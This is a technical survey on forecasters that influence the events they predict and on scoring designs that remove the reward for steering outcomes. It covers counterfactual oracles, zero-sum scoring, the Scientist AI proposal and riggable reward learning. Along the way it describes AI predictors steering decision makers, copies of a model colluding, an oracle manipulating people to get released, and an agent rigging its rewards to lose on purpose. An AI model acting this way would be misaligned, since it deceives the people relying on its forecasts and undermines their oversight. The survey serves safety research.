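The second term is the usual penalty for misreporting. The first term is the honest forecaster's expected score. It is normally fixed, but a forecaster who can influence the event can raise it by making the event more predictable.

Suppose that announcing a forecast p gives an event a probability of 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7), and that the forecaster is rewarded with the negated Brier score. The expected score is then −0.4p² + 0.68p − 0.49. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is p = 0.7, with an expected score of −0.21. The expected score is highest at p = 0.85, where the event has a probability of 0.745 and the expected score is −0.201. Compared with the fixed point, the forecaster gains 0.020 because the event is more predictable and loses only 0.011 because the forecast is inaccurate.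 Announcing p = 1 gives the same expected score as the fixed point.

The number 0.3 is the strength of influence, or how far the probability moves for each unit of change in the report. If we call it α and keep the fixed point at 0.7, the best reports are as follows:

| Influence α | Best report | Probability after the report | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
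| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.120 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.060 |

The error falls again at high α only because the report can't go above 1 while the event keeps moving toward it.

Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin. The stable prediction differs from one half by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal prediction by μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With μ = 0.14 and ε = 0.3, the predictions are 0.7 and 0.85, the same as above.

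Researchers in machine learning often prefer the optimal prediction, since it has the lowest loss by definition. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable predictions can be far from optimal and develop methods for finding predictions with lower loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce the loss: learning, which fits the world as it is, and steering, which moves the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict. A company may be happy to do both. But someone who needs a forecast to make a decision needs it to be accurate, and would choose the stable prediction of 0.7 over the optimal 0.85.

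A prediction's stability is also easier to check than its optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability requires only data collected after the model is deployed, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what every other model would have caused.

### How large the error can be

Near a fixed point, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from making the event more predictable grows in proportion to it. A small enough misreport is therefore worthwhile unless the report has no influence there or G, the convex curve of an honest forecaster's expected score, is flat there. For the Brier score, G is flat only at 0.5.

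Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any smooth, strictly proper score, if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and spread-out distribution, the chance that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero. Even a single fixed point and weak influence don't guarantee honesty. For every strictly proper score and every possible fixed point between 0 and 1, they construct a response with α below 1 that has only that fixed point, but for which some other report scores higher.

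They also limit the size of the error. For two outcomes, the optimal report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| · |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The error can be large if the report has a strong influence (f′) or if the score strongly favors more predictable events (G′). It is smaller if the score penalizes misreporting heavily (G″). For the Brier score, the right-hand side is α times the distance between the report and 0.5. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which equals the error in the table. If α is below 1, dividing the right-hand side by 1 − α gives an upper limit on the distance from the fixed point, which is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15 here.

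The log score's error is at most about 0.22α, compared with at most 0.5α for the Brier score. In the example, a forecaster rewarded by the log score would report 0.79, and the event would have a probability of 0.73. For rare events, though, a small difference in probability can be a large difference in odds.

### Nearly honest reports at a price

With two outcomes, the designer can reduce the bound by choosing a score for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K for every report, so the designer can make the error as small as desired by raising K. With K = 30, the forecaster in the example reports 0.714 and the event has a probability of 0.704.

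The drawback is that the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to e^(Kp). At K = 30, the penalty for the same misreport is about 150 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, and about 3 million times as large at 3/4 as at 1/4. A person would face stakes of cents on one question and thousands of dollars on another. A model trained with this score might learn almost nothing about probabilities where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no other formula avoids the problem, because the unevenness must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

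Under such a score, the forecaster also prefers some fixed points to others. With a large K, the newspaper would report close to 0.9, because G rises with the probability of a run. Reversing the curve, so that G(p) = e^(−Kp), would lead it to report close to 0.1. Choosing the curve this way could be useful to a designer who knows which outcome is better, but it gives the forecaster an incentive to bring that outcome about as well as to predict it.

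With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. When influence is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee is at least roughly proportional to the strength of that influence. The exponential trick fails for a geometric reason. The possible forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and G has contour lines on it like those on a map. To keep the bound small, G must curve sharply relative to its slope in every direction, including along the contours. This forces every contour to bend into a loop too small for the contours to fill the triangle.

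Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and discarded 52 that took too long to solve. Across the remaining 948, the average inaccuracy was 0.100 and the average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so 0.100 corresponds to moving about 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another. Half the reports had an inaccuracy below 0.076, and a quarter had one above 0.138.

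These errors may be weak evidence about real forecasters, because the simulated forecasts had a lot of influence on the outcomes. On average, a change in the forecast in the direction of strongest influence could move the outcome probabilities by more than half as much. Inaccuracy correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with influence (0.31).

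### Audits

Forecasts can also make events less predictable. If a newspaper announces that a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay home. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this as a pull on the event's probability toward 0.5 that grows stronger as the forecast becomes more confident. Suppose the candidate would win with probability 0.9 without a forecast. In Chan's model, announcing 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.64, and the fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting probability, is about 0.78. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score does best to announce 0.70, which leaves the candidate with a probability of 0.83. The forecaster understates the candidate's chances because a bolder forecast would make the race harder to predict.

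Chan models whether audits could prevent such manipulation. The further a forecaster's report is from the event's original probability, the more likely the forecaster is to fail an audit and be fined. If the score is strictly proper and treats the two outcomes symmetrically, no fine is large enough to make honesty optimal unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. As before, the gain from a small enough misreport outweighs the expected fine.

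Larger fines reduce the distortion. In the example with a fixed point of 0.7, suppose the expected fine is c times the squared misreport. The best report falls from 0.85 without audits to 0.743 at c = 1 and 0.711 at c = 5.

Chan proposes dropping the proper score, paying the forecaster a constant amount and relying on the audit alone to punish lying. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from making the event predictable. However, the auditor must be able to tell how far the forecast was from the truth. Chan acknowledges this and is unsure how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A designer could subtract a fine from a model's reward, but would have to estimate the probability that the model was supposed to provide.

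Chan's definition of honesty is also questionable when announcing a forecast makes it less accurate. It requires the forecaster to announce the original probability of 0.9, although doing so would lower the probability to 0.64 and badly mislead anyone who relied on the announcement.

### Learning processes that reach fixed points

The incentive to shift the outcome disappears if the forecaster treats the outcome as given when choosing a report. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability for many similar events, records how often they happen, and announces that frequency next time. In the example with α = 0.3, a forecaster who starts at 1 moves to 0.79, then 0.727, then 0.708, approaching 0.7. Each round removes 70% of the remaining error.

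Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a machine-learning model on new data converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.7 and always moves to the last observed frequency alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, although 0.5 is a fixed point. Moving halfway toward the observed frequency would reach 0.5 in one step.

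Smaller updates also tend toward fixed points if they adjust the report to improve its score on the outcome that just occurred, without accounting for how a different report might have changed that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with policy gradients, the family that includes GRPO, instead targets the performative optimum because it reinforces reports according to the scores they led to. Training may not reach that optimum.

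Whether no-regret learning leads to fixed points depends on what the learner is compared with. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it with someone who gives the best forecast of the outcomes that the learner's own reports produced. Under some technical conditions, the average regret goes to zero exactly when the average difference between the report p and the resulting outcome probabilities f(p) does. The reports need not converge, since a learner could keep switching between fixed points without any regret. If the comparison is instead with the outcomes that other reports would have caused, low regret requires performatively optimal reports.

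A market can reach a similar result without anyone ignoring their influence. Suppose the public sees a weighted average of many traders' forecasts, and each trader receives a proper score. A trader with 1% of the weight has only 1% of the influence, and so little reason to misreport. In the example with α = 0.3, a single forecaster reports 0.85. With ten equal traders, the equilibrium report is about 0.709, and with a hundred it is about 0.701. This assumes the traders act separately and care only about their scores. A large trader can still pull the market's forecast away from a fixed point, even if the small traders all predict the outcome accurately.

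### Which fixed point?

None of these processes is designed to find a good fixed point. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0.59 and repeatedly announces the latest frequency ends at 0.1, while one who starts at 0.61 ends at 0.9. Both are then perfectly calibrated, but the second has made a run nine times as likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues still consider this safer than optimizing the score, because the forecaster isn't choosing the fixed point to serve a goal. They suggest using such forecasters only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data gathered there give no reason to revise the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape outcomes but whose predictions a given set of tests can't distinguish from the truth,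 and asks whether such predictions are valuable.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict. It assumes that part of the outcome, such as the quality of a video, doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a video's average watch time equals its quality plus 1.5 times its predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. Ordinary retraining then makes the predictions grow without limit. Adding a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions makes them converge to values proportional to quality, so they rank the videos correctly.

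The predicted watch times are wrong, however. With a penalty weight of 2, they settle at a third of the actual values. This may be fine for ranking videos, but not for stating probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for their purposes because the penalties make a score improper even when the forecaster has no influence on the outcome.

Hardt's analysis also covers language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If a tenth of the data is always real, the difference between the model's predictions and the real text shrinks by 10% each round. This result assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

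### Detecting influence in deployed systems

A deployed model's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. A model may correctly warn that a patient is likely to be readmitted, but the warning looks mistaken because it prompts extra care that prevents the readmission. Another model may predict that a patient will die, leading doctors to withdraw treatment, so the prediction comes true whether or not the patient could have survived. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students will not graduate so that they can help them, and therefore want those predictions to be wrong.

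Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing whether predictions change outcomes by assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and comparing the two groups' outcomes. Without random assignment, the outcomes could differ even if the predictions had no effect, because a competent model gives different predictions to people who already differ. Their formula for the number of cases needed gives about 190 per group if the prediction changes the probability of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, and about 19,000 per group for a change from 0.5 to 0.51.

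These figures are optimistic. At the sample size the formula gives, the expected test result is exactly at the threshold for significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. The method also assumes that predictions affect everyone the same way. If they help some people and harm others, the effects could cancel out.

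Gower-Winter and Krempl tested their method partly on real datasets, including medical and loan records, but added the predictions' influence on outcomes themselves. Their results show when the test works but don't measure how much deployed models change outcomes. Random predictions would also be hard to justify in the settings that matter most, such as deciding who receives treatment.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a trial on a small group can show about a wider release. In the worst case, people in the trial behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. The paper's guarantee on the model's accuracy therefore weakens as more people respond to the model's predictions. The paper illustrates this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and the example of a job center that offers training to people who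 a model predicts will remain unemployed. The more people the center helps, the less its data can guarantee about how the model would perform elsewhere.

In the example with α = 0.3, a designer could announce 0.6 or 0.8 at random, which would make the event's probability 0.67 or 0.73. Detecting this difference 80% of the time would take about 900 announcements of each, which is feasible for traffic forecasts but not for a run on a particular bank. A designer who can't measure the forecast's influence can instead remove the reward for using it, for example with conditional, counterfactual or zero-sum forecasts.

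## Designs that remove the reward for influencing outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under an ordinary proper score, a forecaster who can influence an event often gains by making it easier to predict. Forecasts usually influence events by changing what people do. One remedy is therefore to have the forecaster predict the result of each possible action and let someone else choose the action.

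### A forecast for each action

Boeken and colleagues give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and policymakers impose distancing whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half. Any forecast above one half then prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast allows it, so no single forecast is accurate. A conditional forecast avoids this by giving a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Both numbers stay correct whatever the policymakers do.

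This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home when no policy requires it, the forecast for "no distancing" is wrong again. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if nothing else is known about how the system works, only this condition guarantees that an accurate conditional forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor choosing a restaurant. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy a particular restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, which changes how much they enjoy it. Listing dishes instead of restaurants as the possible actions reduces this influence but makes the list much longer.

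Conditional forecasts also let forecasters cheat in a new way, because nobody finds out what the rejected actions would have led to. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. In their example, action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, the decision maker takes B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score is −0.56. The lie about A is not penalized because no one tries A, but it halves the decision maker's chance of success.

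Othman and Sandholm prove that every symmetric score, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, has this problem under the same decision rule. They also construct an asymmetric score that avoids it. Damani and colleagues' reward of correctness plus the Brier score shows how this is possible if success counts as a right answer. An honest forecaster then receives p² on average, which is 0.25 for A and 0.06 for B, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision maker to B.

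### Paying for results or choosing at random

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more general asymmetric payment in 2020. The forecaster receives an amount proportional to the decision maker's utility, a numerical measure of how good the outcome is, and so has an incentive to help the decision maker take the best action. But the forecaster has no reason to state probabilities more accurately than the choice requires. In the example, forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0 for B earn as much as the honest ones.

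Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small proper score for the action taken. The score's range must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions, so that a better score can never make up for steering the decision maker to a worse action. If success is worth 1 and the designer adds 0.2 × (1 − squared error), honest reporting earns 0.65 on average, while steering the decision maker to B earns at most 0.41.

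Hudson objects that someone has to write down the utility function, which is often difficult. Rewarding the forecaster for utility also gives it a stake in the outcome. The scheme can fail if an outcome changes what the decision maker wants or makes them unable to report it honestly.

Chen, Kash and colleagues omit the utility function and have the decision maker choose at random, giving every action some chance. The decision maker then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. For example, if action A has the better forecast and a 90% chance of being chosen, and B has a 10% chance, a score on B counts nine times as much as the same score on A. The division cancels each action's probability when the forecaster's expected reward is calculated, so that reward is the sum of the expected scores for A and B, whichever the decision maker favors, and honest forecasts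 maximize both.

The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take actions they believe are bad. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking a terrible action because of a random draw, or that they know the exact probabilities with which they would choose each action. Making the terrible action very unlikely doesn't help much in training. If its probability were one in a million, the learner would receive feedback on it about once in a million decisions, and that feedback would be multiplied by a million.

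### Scoring predictors against each other

In Hudson's own solution, two or more predictors each forecast the result of every action. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores, a rule Kilgour and Gerchak proposed for contests. The scores depend only on the forecasts for the action taken. This design needs neither a utility function in the score nor random choices. If the decision maker switches to a more predictable action, honest predictors' scores all rise equally, so the differences between them stay the same. According to a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, the same cancellation removes any reward for making the world less predictable.

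The decision maker uses the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium this action really is the best one and all the predictors forecast its result honestly. The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor never expects a negative payment, whichever action the decision maker takes. Payments add up to zero, so every predictor must expect zero in equilibrium. Any situation in which a predictor could expect more is therefore not an equilibrium.

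Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of success and B has a 0.25 chance, but Alice and Bob both report 0.2 for A. The decision maker takes B, and both earn 0. If Alice reported 0.5 instead, the decision maker would take A, and she would beat Bob by 0.22 on average under the log score. Now suppose they both exaggerate B's chance as 0.6. Alice could report 0.25 without changing the decision, because Bob would still report 0.6, and she would beat him by 0.25 on average.

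| Payment | Honest forecasts | Claiming 0.2 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Log score divided by the chance of the action | −1.26 | −1.48 |
| Log score minus an honest rival's | 0 | −0.22 |

*Average payment when A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25.*

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score has this property, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. A long list of actions isn't a serious obstacle, because the decision maker can find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other. Forecasts for rejected actions are less reliable, because a moderate error in them usually doesn't lower the forecaster's score. A decision maker who wants those forecasts to be honest too can choose at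 random among only the actions they would be willing to take, so they never have to risk a catastrophic one.

### Private knowledge and collusion

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. A predictor who knows more than a rival has a reason to steer the decision toward the actions where that advantage is largest. Suppose Alice knows that B has a 0.4 chance of success, while Bob's honest estimate is 0.25, and both know that A has a 0.5 chance. If Alice reports 0.4 for B, the decision maker takes A and Alice earns nothing. If she reports 0.51, the decision maker takes B. Exaggerating lowers her expected Brier score by 0.012, but Bob's error lowers his by 0.023, so she comes out ahead and honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Hudson names the assumption of shared information as the main gap in the theory and suggests that it matters less when both predictors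 are part of the same model.

Using one model for both predictors could lead to collusion, however. The predictors' payments always add up to zero, so as a group they neither gain nor lose money by deceiving the decision maker. If Alice and Bob both claim 0.2 for A, their only incentive to break the arrangement is the profit one of them could make by doing so. Two copies of a model might not take that profit if they reason identically, or if both want the decision maker to take B for some other reason. Hudson considers groups that change their reports together, but only to raise their own scores.

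Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker favored actions with higher expected utility, and Hudson designed the training so that the predictor could learn how its forecasts affected the choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the predictor became more accurate about the action taken, because it steered the decision maker toward actions with predictable outcomes. Its accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and utility kept growing.

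In a second experiment, Hudson started from predictors that had already learned to steer. Scoring a predictor against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as preventing it from learning through its effect on the choice, as expected, because the two methods produce nearly identical updates. Scoring two different forecasts from the same model, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network, removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson suspects that this version led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. These results come from a toy problem in which influence on the choice was built in, so they don't show how a language model would behave.

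### Paying only for the error

Hudson assumes a decision maker who responds sensibly to forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that if people might respond in any way, the usual proper scores can't guarantee accurate forecasts, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take. Suppose people respond to an accurate forecast by taking an action that succeeds half the time, and to any other forecast by taking one that succeeds 90% of the time. An accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.25. A forecaster who reports 0.85 instead of 0.9 for the more successful action gets a higher score, about −0.09.

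Their solution is to remove the part of the score that depends on how predictable the event is. For the Brier score, this leaves only the penalty for misreporting, (p − q)². The designer doesn't know p, but can estimate the penalty from repeated outcomes. With two independent events that follow the same forecast q and the same action, and results x₁ and x₂ recorded as 1 or 0, the estimate is simply the product of the two errors:

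(x₁ − q)(x₂ − q).

If each event has probability p, this product averages (p − q)². Using it as a penalty gives the forecaster no reward for making the event predictable. In the example where announcing q gives an event a probability of 0.7 + 0.3(q − 0.7), the average penalty is 0.49(q − 0.7)². The best report is therefore the accurate one, 0.7, whereas under the Brier score it was 0.85.

The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it doesn't suit one-off events. The outcomes also have to be independent. If one shock tends to produce both, the average penalty includes their covariance, and the forecaster may gain by changing how strongly the outcomes are correlated. Even when the method works perfectly, it doesn't determine which accurate forecast the forecaster makes, because all of them have an average penalty of 0. If forecasting a 0.1 chance of a bank run would make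 the chance 0.1, and forecasting 0.9 would make it 0.9, the two forecasts are penalized equally. In Othman and Sandholm's example, lying about A no longer raises the forecaster's expected score, but it doesn't lower it either.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring a forecaster only on forecasts that can't have influenced anyone. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

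1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a proper score. They call this an erasure.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives 0 and the operators shut it down before they read the answer.

The oracle earns nothing from an answer that people read, so it has no reason to write one that manipulates them, even if manipulation would get the oracle released. Its best answer is its honest expectation of what would happen if nobody read the answer. This argument holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

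One illustration of the design used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. When the public saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. If a company would earn 6 without publication, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have remained accurate after publication.

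Whether this gap matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that their own response will prove wrong, so the useful forecast for them is one that assumes nobody will read it. Such a forecast can mislead people who want to know what will actually happen. If announcing that a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning would lower that chance to 0.64, a counterfactual oracle would still report 0.9. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading such an answer already knows that its assumption of no readers is false.

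The design also restricts which questions people can ask. The system must be able to score the answer automatically, and the event in question has to take place even when the answer stays hidden. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors would have to test it even if the oracle's answer was erased. The oracle gets feedback only on erased answers, so if 1% of answers are erased, it learns from one question in a hundred.

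After an erasure, people must also not seek the answer elsewhere. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which brings the influence back. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking again, but this rule is harder to enforce when several organizations run their own oracles.

Later work relaxes parts of the design. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the design doesn't need a reward and can use a system that predicts the next item in a sequence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they make the system ignore the consequences of its predictions.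 Whether they do depends on which counterfactual the designer uses and how the trained model represents it internally.

### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely on the training process instead of a special payment. Their proposed Scientist AI has at its center a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training moves its estimates toward the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset. The main requirements are:

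- The dataset separates facts from claims. A web page saying that the Earth is flat becomes the fact that a certain source made this claim on a certain date.
- Only the posterior minimizes the training objective.
- The Predictor can estimate what would happen if someone announced a given forecast, but these effects never feed back into its training.
- Developers don't reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to what happens after deployment, or what they expect to happen.
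- Any choice about what to release belongs to ordinary code outside the Predictor, which follows explicit rules that people can audit. This code withholds a forecast if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

In the bank run example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of a run after each possible announcement. The outside code would look for announcements that remain accurate once published, and find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It could then follow a rule to choose the least harmful of these and publish 0.1. The system would still influence the outcome, but people could inspect the rule it uses.

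Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They count a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind the safety check would still raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen limit. They group randomly initialized Predictors with similar training loss and find the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. The probability is at most this share times the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

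The proof takes only a few lines, so the case for safety depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each wrong safety judgment had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. Independence would be a poor assumption for a neural network, because a single flaw, such as never recognizing a certain kind of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

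They argue that the increase during training should be small because nothing in the training signal pushes training toward dangerous Predictors. In practice, researchers can't compute either number directly. They could disprove the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't show that it's true.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can't reduce its prediction error in a training run by making the world more predictable, because the dataset is fixed before the run starts. Later observations enter only as ordinary data for a new run. This removes the direct reward for influencing outcomes, but repeated retraining can still settle on one self-fulfilling forecast, as in the bank example. Hudson lists other ways steering could arise, including economic competition between models and a model that learned from historical data but accounts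 for its own effect on events after deployment. The rule against selecting on consequences covers the developer's choices between versions, but it can't control which models succeed in a market.

Another worry is that the Predictor might pursue a hidden goal while appearing honest. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require keeping up a coordinated pattern of errors that training doesn't reward. The system must also express its intermediate reasoning as statements that the Predictor assigns probabilities to, so a false explanation should cause inconsistencies that training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this check could miss knowledge a model can't put into words.

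The paper is a theoretical argument about a system that its authors have not built. It specifies what the step separating facts from claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Its guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built around the Predictor. The guarantee also measures risk by the posterior's own estimates, so it would miss hazards that the data don't reveal. It assumes that many forecasts, each safe enough to release, don't together create an unacceptable risk.

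### Reporting a set of answers

The outside code in Bengio and colleagues' design still has to choose among forecasts when more than one would come true. Heitzig thinks hidden goals could influence any such choice and proposes removing the choice. The oracle would instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number becomes the actual probability of success. With no answer, the probability is 0.4. Heitzig calls a set self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result when readers act on the whole set, any part of it, or no answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which exists by a theorem about ordered structures. If the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, the set contains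 only the ordinary forecast.

The rule is simplest if the answer must be an interval. Suppose a higher announced number never lowers the chance of success, small changes in it have small effects, and announcing a range never leads to a result outside those that its individual values would produce. The oracle then starts from 0.4 and works out that announcing it would lead to a chance of success of about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 would lead to about 0.23, and the sequence continues toward 0.1. The reported interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4.

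This interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either would come true if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling number, but here it produces an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set can be awkward. In a version of the example where vague answers unsettle the founder, it consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points.

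The oracle has nothing left to choose, but the designer must still decide which variant to use and whether to require an interval. The designer can train the underlying predictor with an ordinary proper score, because the predictor estimates a single probability for each hypothetical report. However, people see only one report each time, so the outcomes don't show how they would have reacted to the others. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate those reactions.

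## Learned reward functions that the agent can steer

The designs in the previous section stop an agent from gaining reward by changing the outcome, but they assume the reward rule is given. Many systems instead learn what to reward from people's feedback. If an agent acts while it learns, it can influence that feedback, and therefore what it will be rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent would gain by doing so. The agent can change the standard that the evaluator applies, which is a different problem from the evaluator making mistakes.

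In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the child scores 10 after hearing "banker" and only 1 after hearing "doctor". A child who cares only about the score should ask whichever parent is more likely to say "banker".

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent did and observed. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R after each history h. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a designer should want the learning process to have.

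A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not set. Formally, there must be a rule P(R | w) that fixes the probability of each reward function in each possible world w, such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) · P(w | h).

The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which world it is in.

Unriggability is a weaker property, which concerns averages. Let R̄(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if the expected result of learning,

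Σ_h P(h | π) · R̄(h),

is the same for every policy π, and stays the same for every way of continuing from any point along the way. The agent then can't push its learning toward one reward function on average.

The same child, with the same rule for learning from answers, can be in any of three situations, depending on what answers the parents might give.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
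|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, equally likely to be either | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Any of the four combinations, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and picks a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

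With all four combinations equally likely, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds of each goal, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that the right goal is banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that it is medicine. Either child still thinks this world is possible, so P(R | w) would have to make the right goal in it certainly banking and also certainly medicine, which no rule can do.

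### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can do serious damage even when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to earn 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent does best to swap the rewards and lose.

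The definition doesn't capture this because it averages the reward functions regardless of which one applies in which situation. The swap doesn't change the average, but it rewards the agent for a black win exactly when the agent plays white.

### What the theorems guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent may change its beliefs about the world as it observes more, but under any plan, the expected value of its future beliefs equals its current beliefs. If the reward function depends only on the world, the expected reward function can't depend on the plan either.

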